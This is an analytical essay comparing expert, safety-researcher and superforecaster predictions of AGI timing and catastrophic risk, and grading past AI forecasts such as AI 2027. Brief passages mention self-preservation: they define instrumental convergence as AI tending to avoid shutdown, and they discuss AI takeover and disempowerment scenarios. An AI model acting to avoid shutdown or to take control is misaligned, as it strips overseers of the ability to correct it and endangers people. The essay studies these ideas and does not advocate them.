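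Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that leaders of the top laboratories expect AGI within one to four years, or by about 2030. That timeline fits Amodei's forecast better than Hassabis's. Hassabis's range of 2030 to 2035 includes the median dates of both the safety leaders and the security specialists.

### Comparing forecasts of catastrophe

The median safety leader also gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. In LEAP's Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's people (over 800 million today) within five years. The table compares the median answers with those of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed.

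| Group | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, by 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP's experts | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
| LEAP's experts | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100, if AI progress is rapid | 10% |
| LEAP's experts | Any cause kills over 10% of people, by 2100, if AI progress is rapid | 15% |
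| AI Impacts' researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | 10% |

Safety leaders' risk estimates are between two and a half and twelve times as high as those of LEAP's experts, but the two groups were estimating different outcomes, so the ratio doesn't show how much more risk the safety leaders see. The safety leaders' estimates include AI systems taking permanent control of the world and killing almost nobody, which LEAP's definition leaves out. LEAP does count a disaster that kills a billion people and leaves the rest in charge, while the safety leaders' estimates exclude it.

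The difference between the two surveys' questions could matter a lot. An expert who gives a 4% chance to AI causing human extinction and a 21% chance to an AI takeover with few deaths would answer 4% in LEAP's survey and 25% in the safety leaders' survey. Probably few LEAP experts think this way, but several safety leaders made a similar distinction. One put extinction below 10% but still saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

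The safety leaders' question also covered every cause, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and it didn't assume any particular pace of AI progress. LEAP's 2% and 10% each depend on how capable AI becomes by 2030. To get an overall figure, suppose that rapid progress has a 20% chance, the median LEAP experts gave in February, and that all other futures carry the 2% risk of the slow scenario. The overall risk is then

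0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because moderate progress is presumably more dangerous than slow progress.

AI Impacts' question is a better match for the one put to safety leaders, since both are about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Safety leaders' estimates were roughly twice as high as those of published AI researchers, with a median of 25% compared with 10% and a mean of 34% compared with 18.3%.

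Early AGI dates explain little of this difference. Among the 59 safety leaders, the correlation between AGI date and risk was only −0.25, so the date explains about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. IST's specialists expect AGI a year earlier than the safety leaders do, yet most put the chance of human extinction within fifty years below 1%.

### Different definitions and assumptions

Part of the seventeen-year gap between the safety leaders' date and LEAP's conditional median comes from differences in the questions. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system that outperforms most professionals, has reached the market and is accepted as AGI by a majority of the panel, whereas safety leaders were asked only when someone could build machines that do 90% of jobs.

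But their definition is harder to meet in one respect, because it includes physical work. One safety leader wrote that their own dates would be one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs.

In their forecasts, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project now also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. LEAP's panelists don't make this assumption when they forecast AGI. In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Someone who expects such restrictions to cause long delays could accept Kokotajlo's date under his assumption and still give LEAP a much later one.

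### Who joins each group

Many safety researchers entered the field because they already expected AGI soon, and this self-selection can have a large effect. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 computer scientists, 200 expect AGI by 2035. If 10% of those 200 go into AI safety, but only 1% of the other 800 do, the safety field gets 20 people who expect AGI by 2035 and 8 who don't. About 71% of the safety researchers then expect AGI by 2035, compared with 20% of the whole group. In the actual survey, 73% of safety leaders gave a date of 2035 or earlier.

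The spread of the answers also suggests strong selection. Half of the safety leaders gave dates between 2031 and 2036, and none of the 59 gave a date later than 2045, which is earlier than the median date from LEAP's experts.

A critic of the survey objected that the summit had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of opinion, which he thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. The organizers accepted that people with similar views were overrepresented, but doubted that their suggested reading had much influence on the answers. The critic's objection was more about priorities than dates, but selective invitations can narrow the range of views on both.

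Public forecasting sites have a similar problem. In early 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was AGI by about 2033, on a definition that is easier to meet than most. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, suggests that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI. It contrasts them with 33 superforecasters who, in 2022, gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2048 on the same definition. But ChatGPT came out between the two sets of forecasts, so the difference can't be due only to who was forecasting.

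### What the labs know first

Staff at AI companies see new models before anyone else. When LEAP's eighth wave began in April 2026, AI could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had nearly reached 3.4 hours by early May. Anthropic's staff presumably knew well before then that the model was unusually capable.

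Access to unreleased models gives insiders an advantage of months. That can explain why they and outsiders expect different things next year, but it only weakly explains a gap of seventeen years. Most security officials don't have this access, yet IST's respondents gave dates as early as the safety leaders'.

Private information would matter more if it revealed that AI was already speeding up AI research. Lifland and colleagues report that in Anthropic's surveys of its employees, estimates of how much faster AI makes them at coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. They suspect that the employees overestimate the effect. METR's study of programmers found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo settles on a speedup of 2 times, between the two sources. Some of the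 information that only insiders have therefore consists of employees' impressions of their own company's product.

### Money and careers

AI companies have an incentive to predict that AGI is close, because they need very large investments and investors are more likely to provide them if they believe it. Safety researchers have a weaker version of this incentive, since donors have less reason to fund work on a distant problem. University researchers may have the opposite incentive. A professor whose methods compete with large language models has something to lose if scaling up those models is enough to reach AGI.

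There is little direct evidence of how much these incentives affect forecasts. LEAP found no clear tendency for people in the AI industry to expect faster progress than other experts. In Field's survey, industry staff were slightly less likely than academics to agree that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, with averages of 2.29 and 2.40 on a five-point scale. But Field's industry averages suggest that only about fourteen industry staff answered the question. Engineers also don't have to raise money as chief executives do.

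Financial interest also doesn't easily explain why company leaders talk about danger. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that thinking this technology is without risk would be "an act of hubris or insanity". A cynic can reply that calling a product dangerous also makes it sound powerful. An anonymous survey of lab executives that rewarded accuracy would be more informative than their public statements, because the executives would gain nothing by exaggerating.

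### Familiarity with safety arguments

Field tested whether skeptics simply haven't encountered the arguments for taking AI risk seriously. He asked his 111 experts how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract states that only 21% had heard of it, but his results show that 21% knew it at least fairly well.)

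People who knew the safety ideas were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

The relationship was weak, though. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Field also can't tell whether learning the ideas made people worried or whether worried people sought them out. Most of his safety researchers came from a single AI safety fellowship, where they would have met these terms as part of their work.

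Field also ran a small experiment on whether knowledge changes minds. Each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but he found no statistically significant effect. The test was weak, because participants read for only a few minutes and only 87 people got past that stage of the survey.

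Longer exposure hasn't removed the disagreement either. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and specialists discussed existential risks for months and still disagreed substantially about AI. So unfamiliarity probably explains some individuals' skepticism about danger but not most of the gap between groups. It explains even less of the disagreement about dates, since a person can understand instrumental convergence and still expect AGI in 2080.

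### Whether AI will speed up AI research

People also disagree about whether AI will accelerate its own development. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes two reactions to researchers' growing use of AI. Some observers see the start of a loop in which AI keeps improving itself, while others see AI as an ordinary tool in work that people still direct.

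LEAP's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, included questions meant to gauge experts' views on this loop. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected top AI companies' market value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by 2030. That increase of about 40% seems low if the typical expert thinks AI will soon do most of the researchers' work. The forecast isn't conclusive evidence, because companies could hire more people as they grow, or investors could lose confidence for other reasons.

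The experts' written explanations suggest why their views differ. Some thought high valuations and rapid data center construction were signs of a bubble. If spending collapses, companies will have less computing power for automated research. Others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenue without requiring more staff. If agents can do work that would otherwise require new hires, the labs may be among the first to use them that way. Data center forecasts alone aren't enough to tell these views apart, because someone who expects a bubble to burst in 2032 may still expect a lot of construction by 2030.

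Lifland and colleagues offer a simple calculation that makes the disagreement more precise. Let U be the speedup that AI gives programmers today, so that U − 1 is the improvement over working without AI. They assume that this improvement doubles every D months, and Kokotajlo estimates that an automated coder corresponds to a speedup of 20. The wait is then

months = D × log₂(19 / (U − 1))

With Kokotajlo's estimates of U = 2 and D = 5, the answer is about 21 months, or spring 2028. Starting from U = 1.04, the bottom of METR's range, moves the date only to spring 2030. Even if the improvement also took a year to double, the date would be 2035.

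People who accept steady doubling get early dates even from fairly pessimistic numbers. Someone who expects AGI around 2050 more likely thinks the doubling will stop, or that an automated coder will still be a long way from doing every office job.

### What remains when the definitions match

The safety leaders' definition of AGI closely resembles AI Impacts' definition of full automation of labor, including the instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. The main difference is that the safety leaders' definition covers 90% of jobs instead of all of them.

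The researchers' dates were 2098 for full automation and 2042 for HLMI, which are 65 years and only nine years after the safety leaders' date of 2033 for AGI. The HLMI date had moved five years earlier over the fourteen months before December 2024. At that rate, it would have been about 2037 when the safety leaders answered, another fourteen months later. The last 10% of jobs could easily account for the remaining four years.

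AI researchers either roughly agree with safety leaders or disagree by decades, depending on which of the researchers' answers we use. Better matching can't settle this, because the researchers' answers vary more with the question's wording than the two groups differ on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

The difference from LEAP's experts is probably more robust. LEAP's stricter requirements might account for several years of it, but LEAP also leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier. A gap of perhaps a decade remains, though this is a rough judgment.

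Wording doesn't explain all of the difference, because the groups still disagree when they answer the same question. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, compared with 46% for the AI specialists, of whom there were only five. In Field's survey, which gave everyone the same definition of AGI, safety researchers' average agreement that existing methods can produce it was 3.57, more than a point higher than the average for academics.

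The gap is much larger for extreme risks. A 2024 study asked people who were worried about AI and people who were skeptical for the probability that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median worried participant said 32% and the median skeptic said 1%. The researchers chose participants for their opposing views, so these figures don't measure how far apart whole professions are. But they do show that people can disagree widely even when they answer the same question.

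### Whether to trust insiders more or less

Insiders have spent far more time on the subject. LEAP's median expert spent less than an hour on each of the first surveys, which covered many topics, while the AI Futures Project spends months on timelines and publishes its assumptions so that others can change them. Insiders also tend to notice new capabilities early. In Wave 4, LEAP's median expert expected AI to solve 33% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

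Their forecasts of AGI are nevertheless unstable. Lifland's median moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November, partly because the group found errors in its model. In 2026 he moved his forecasts earlier. Frequent updating is reasonable when the evidence changes quickly, but it means a date from any one month deserves little confidence.

Insiders also influence each other. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks well-known forecasters and finds that everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They may all have responded sensibly to the same new AI models. But Kokotajlo says he chose a doubling time of five months partly out of deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if each had worked alone. Lifland and colleagues also admit they may have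 unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen results from a simplified version of the forecasting model before choosing some of his numbers.

Insiders' early access and close attention help them most in forecasting what AI systems will be able to do in the next year or two. They help much less in forecasting whether machines will do 90% of all jobs, which also depends on robots, costs and the details of work that few AI researchers have done. On such questions, a safety leader's forecast deserves about as much weight as that of any other well-informed person. Because the summit attracted people who already thought alike, their 59 similar answers should count for much less than 59 independent ones.

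## Whose forecasts about AI have been accurate so far

Since 2021, enough forecasts about AI have reached their target dates to start checking who was right. Experts outside the AI companies have usually underestimated AI systems. People with short timelines have predicted capabilities more accurately, although *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario from this group, predicted faster progress than has occurred. There is much less evidence about the accuracy of forecasts of AI's social effects.

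### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The largest test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists debated threats to humanity. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The questions covered climate technology and weapons as well as AI.

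The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. The first three are scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems).

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% |
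| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events with a 9% probability happen about one time in eleven, so a single surprise of this size would mean little. The four results in the table were not independent, because all of them depended on language models improving quickly. Anyone who underestimated that improvement would have got all four wrong together, so the table is closer to one large surprise than to four. Multiplying the four probabilities, which gives about 3 in 100,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the specialists, therefore makes the record look worse than it is.

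The specialists were clearly more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Climate technology may help explain this, because both groups expected too much from it and the specialists were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. Superforecasters seem to expect less from new technology in general, which made them more accurate than specialists on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

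Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a single participant's forecast, which is a good reason for surveys to report medians. Even the median didn't clearly beat the formula that extended the current trend.

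Short-range accuracy did not show whose long-range forecasts to trust, although the organizers had hoped it would. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the results support neither the participants who worried most about AI nor those who worried least. This is a weak test, though, since forecasting hydrogen prices well is poor evidence of insight into human extinction.

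### Why the superforecasters were too low

An earlier experiment produced similar errors. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of four benchmarks through the forecasting company Hypermind. He reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that after one year the actual results were far into the upper tail of the forecasters' predictions. He had also underestimated progress, so he registered his own forecasts for the following year.

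In the results to mid-2023, Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities best matched what happened. Sarma and colleagues add that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. Knowing the field probably helped, but it can't have been essential, since anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so following AI closely may be enough.

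Low expectations for spending may help explain what the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament missed. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the participants' expectations with estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Superforecasters expected spending on training AI to grow by 6% to 11% a year, and experts by 6% to 20%, whereas Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. People who expect spending to grow slowly have less reason to expect much better models. Epoch AI's range was itself an estimate, however, so the comparison doesn't show whether the participants' forecasts were accurate.

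### Later forecasts that AI overtook

Biosecurity specialists also underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 specialists and 22 leading generalist forecasters when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top virologists. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the full test, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

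The median specialist also put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. By the specialists' own estimates, AI had reached a level that raises the risk fivefold, and had done so years earlier than they expected. But the 1.5% estimate is untested, and specialists who misjudged how hard the test would be for AI may also have misjudged how much passing it would raise the risk.

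AI progress has overtaken, or nearly overtaken, two forecasts by LEAP's experts. One was about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The experts expected AI to solve only 14% of them in 2026 and 33% in 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost at once. A reader pointed out under the Forecasting Research Institute's post that this leap was smaller than it sounds, because the hard set contained only 15 problems. The best earlier models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

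The other concerned METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete, in this case with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the Mythos preview's result in May 2026 was 3 hours and 6 minutes. With more than seven months of the year left, that was 18 minutes short of the experts' year-end forecast and already above the public's forecast of 3 hours.

These cases are weaker evidence against the experts than they look, because underestimates are exposed sooner than overestimates. If AI reaches the score forecast for 2030 in 2025, the forecast was clearly too low, but nobody can be sure that a forecast was too high until 2030. A list of forecasts that AI has already overtaken will therefore consist almost entirely of underestimates, even if the same experts overestimated progress just as often. The 2022 tournament is better evidence on this point, since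 its resolved questions include several on which people expected too much.

### The Millennium Prize question

LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That may already have happened. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (26 November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the remaining problems. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

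A computer check is strong evidence that the steps of the proof follow from one another. People still have to confirm that the formal statement it proves is the Riemann hypothesis and that it adds no hidden assumptions. The prize committee is unlikely to make an award before late 2028, but LEAP's question didn't require a prize.

If the proof holds up, the answer is yes, fourteen years before the deadline. The experts' 60% would not be a bad forecast, since they thought the event more likely than not, but most of them could have been more confident. Their probabilities for earlier dates would be a harder test.

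Mathematicians have quickly started using AI. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

### A survey of people with short timelines

The best test of the fast side is a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. It attracted 421 people, mostly through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened:

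| Question | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
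| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

This is a good record on benchmarks, and the group wasn't too optimistic overall. Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, so respondents had a reasonable sense of their own uncertainty.

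The combined FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect, but partly by luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low and those made afterwards were about 10% too high, so the errors mostly offset each other.

Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected the three companies' annualized revenue to double or triple, which would have produced at most $19.2 billion even from the correct end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew 4.8 times. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the true figure, the worst result in the survey.

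Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the danger ratings it gave to its own models. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. For chemical, biological and similar weapons they gave only 30%, and OpenAI raised that rating as well. So even people who expected fast progress underestimated AI's biological abilities, as the biosecurity specialists had. (OpenAI dropped a fourth rating, for persuasion, before anyone could grade it.)

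Those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but chance could easily explain the difference. People can have long timelines without expecting low benchmark scores. Ege Erdil, for example, has argued for timelines of several decades, and Epoch AI suggests that people like him disagree with short-timeline forecasters mainly about how much benchmark scores matter.

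Some prominent insiders did well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) reports that three of the project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Ajeya Cotra, who has long worked on AI timelines, came third. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

### How *AI 2027* compares with events

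The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes, roughly month by month, how AI might take over AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its authors have graded it twice. For each measurable prediction, they estimate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of what AI 2027 had predicted. That figure averages the predictions within each category, then averages the categories. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, which the authors consider less informative than capabilities. The authors were grading their own forecast, so it is somewhat reassuring that they chose the method that gave the lower score.

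The accuracy of AI 2027's individual forecasts varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model managed 74.5%. It predicted that the leading company's annualized revenue would reach $18 billion, and OpenAI's reached about $20 billion. It also predicted a company valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, which OpenAI reached four months later.

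The grade for the forecast of METR's time horizon depends on which prediction counts. Progress has been 0.66 times as fast as the forecasters' published graph showed, but that graph contained an error. Compared with what their model should have produced, progress has been 1.04 times as fast. The 0.66 grade seems fairer, because forecasters should answer for what they published.

The forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research scored worst, partly because the authors now think they overestimated the speedup at the start of 2025. Today's figure is therefore similar to their original figure for that time. One of them explains in a reply on Second Thoughts that the low score mostly reflects this correction and is weaker evidence about the rate of improvement since then.

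By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had raised the authors' estimate to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as the central figure. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the update also removed older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the scenario had done badly.

The scenario's written predictions also had mixed results. Its authors thought the section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, was very accurate. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. In it, China merges its leading AI projects and makes computing power a national priority, which doesn't seem to have happened. Chinese models were about four months behind the American leaders, compared with six in the scenario.

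*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, found a smaller delay on the OSWorld benchmark, where an AI agent passed the scenario's August 2025 score on 3 October.

The authors used this pace to adjust their dates. They published 21 months before the start of 2027. At 65% of the predicted speed, those 21 months of progress take about 32 months, so the events predicted for January 2027 would happen in December 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved the critical period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

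This calculation assumes that the world is following the scenario's path more slowly, which people who hold the gradual view deny. They could accept the 75% figure for 2025 and 2026 and still expect no explosion afterwards. For those years, the authors mostly predicted steady improvement in models and steady growth in spending and revenue. Their distinctive claim is about what happens once AI does most AI research, and the time for which they predicted this has not arrived. They doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

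The AI Futures Project has since made a bolder forecast. Its update of 10 November 2026 is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat less than even, and he worries that some people are overreacting to recent news. Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* put the chance of that at about 6%, so this disagreement between lab leaders and safety researchers can soon be checked.

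Forecasters who expect fast AI progress have sometimes underestimated it. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a safety researcher says he had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on software tasks whose results are easy to check as on METR's tasks. It now seems to be about twenty times as long.

### Predictions by people who hold the gradual view

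People who hold the gradual view seem to have published few predictions for specific dates that have already passed. Their main claims are about decades, and "adoption will be slow" is hard to grade after a year.

*My AI Predictions for 2027* is an exception because it gives a date. Its author thought *AI 2027* was badly wrong, and his own predictions for the end of 2027 include that nothing particularly scary will happen beyond what had already happened in 2025, and that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". The end of 2027 is more than a year away, and even then people may not agree on whether he was right. If AI doubles the speed of programmers at an AI company, as Kokotajlo estimates, readers could disagree about whether that is meaningful self-improvement or just a good tool.

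In the 2025 survey, the half of respondents with longer timelines forecast as accurately as the half with shorter timelines. Both halves answered the same questions under the same rule, so this is the closest thing to a graded record for the gradual view. But the longer-timeline half represents that view poorly, because 90% of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040.

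Superforecasters are another imperfect substitute. Their record shows that expecting little technical progress has been a mistake, but it doesn't show that expecting slow adoption was wrong, because someone can predict that an AI will win a gold medal in mathematics and still think that hospitals will take thirty years to change.

### How few forecasts of social effects have resolved

Only two of the 11 questions in the 2025 survey, those on revenue and public concern, measured AI's effects outside the companies' own tests and safety ratings. The grading of *AI 2027* also used revenue and public concern, and added company valuations, so all these forecasts together test only about three such effects.

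Forecasters who expected fast AI progress clearly overestimated how much public concern would grow. Survey respondents expected it to grow about fivefold, but it rose by less than a percentage point. *AI 2027* calls public attention its biggest predictive error, but says it probably chose a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent than it was a year earlier.

An older forecast failed in a similar way. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, described how AI might develop over the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that he got nearly everything right. His errors on capabilities were partly in the cautious direction, as when AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years before he expected. But he also predicted a wave of AI-generated propaganda, and it didn't arrive. (The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*,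 so he is a friendly judge.)

Revenue doesn't fit the idea that people who forecast fast AI progress exaggerate its social effects. The survey's respondents were probably more optimistic about AI than almost any other group, yet they expected only about half of the actual revenue. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive as quickly as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as quickly as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI notes that revenue may be a counterexample, since customers presumably pay for AI because they find it useful.

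Even so, $30.4 billion is about 0.1% of the US economy. New technologies often grow fast when they are small, so a nearly fivefold rise in sales in a year doesn't settle whether AI will transform society.

None of the resolved questions in these exercises were about employment, wages or economic growth, where the transformative and gradual views differ most. The 2022 tournament includes questions on labor-force participation in rich countries and on software's share of the American economy, but they resolve in 2030. Another question, on whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, also resolves in 2030. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

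## What the transformative and the gradual view each predict

Before anyone can score the transformative and gradual views, their supporters have to state what they expect, step by step.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed statement of the transformative view. The best-known statement of the gradual view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published two weeks later. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so they aren't predicting that AI will matter little.

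### The steps in *AI 2027*

Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's main authors, went through it in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The table lists the scenario's main steps and, for each, a development that would stop the sequence from continuing.

| Step | Date in the scenario | What would break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Early 2026, by 1.5 times | Programmers work faster, but research doesn't |
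| AI automates coding | Early 2027 | People still have to do much of the programming |
| AI automates the rest of AI research | During 2027 | Experiments or new ideas hold everything up |
| AI far surpasses people at every cognitive task | About a year after coding | Each improvement takes longer than the last |
| Society changes | Robots build robots from 2028, and AI runs almost everything by 2030 | Factories, firms and laws change at their usual pace |

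A forecaster who gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give all five together only about a 33% chance. All five could also happen, but later than forecast.

When the authors began writing, 2027 was roughly Daniel Kokotajlo's median, but they never agreed on it as a group. By publication his median had moved to 2028, while Lifland's and Thomas Larsen's were both 2031. They still saw 2027 as one of the most likely single years, which is consistent with thinking a later date was more likely overall. By November 2025 the medians were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen.

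Lifland also explains why readers shouldn't treat every detail as a forecast. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any one month is that it won't happen, but over two years the chance is about 52%. A story that always followed the best guess would contain too few surprises, so the scenario includes some unlikely events. A fair test should therefore focus on the main steps rather than details such as China's theft of the leading American model.

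The scenario has one ending in which AI systems kill almost everyone and another in which people keep control. The economy changes at a similar speed in both, so testing the transformative view doesn't require settling how dangerous AI is.

### Whether automated research would keep accelerating

The argument for a jump in capability is that better AI does research faster, which produces better AI sooner. But discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so this feedback loop could speed up or slow down.

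Suppose that AI does all the research and works twice as fast each time AI software becomes twice as good. Suppose also that each doubling takes k times as much research as the one before. Then

time for the next doubling = (k / 2) × time for the last doubling

If k is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 9 months and just under 7. Even an endless series of doublings would fit into 48 months, although physical limits would stop it first. If k is 3, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though AI does all the work. Automating research therefore leads to an explosion only if research speeds up faster than it gets harder.

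Kapoor and Narayanan, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that research can speed up this much. They point out that AI already does a significant part of AI research, and that this research still depends on computing power, money and real-world data. They add that AI researchers concentrate on popular ideas, as they did when most of them neglected neural networks for decades, and that a million automated researchers might do the same.

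In its 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project accepts that conformity could slow AI research, as it could any field, but says the available measures show rapid progress. Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that automation would increase gradually, with no single moment when AI starts to improve itself. The project agrees that there will be no such moment, but notes that exponential growth can be both gradual and extremely fast. This answers the point about gradual change well, but it doesn't show that k is below 2, and the project makes its case for a large jump in a separate forecast.

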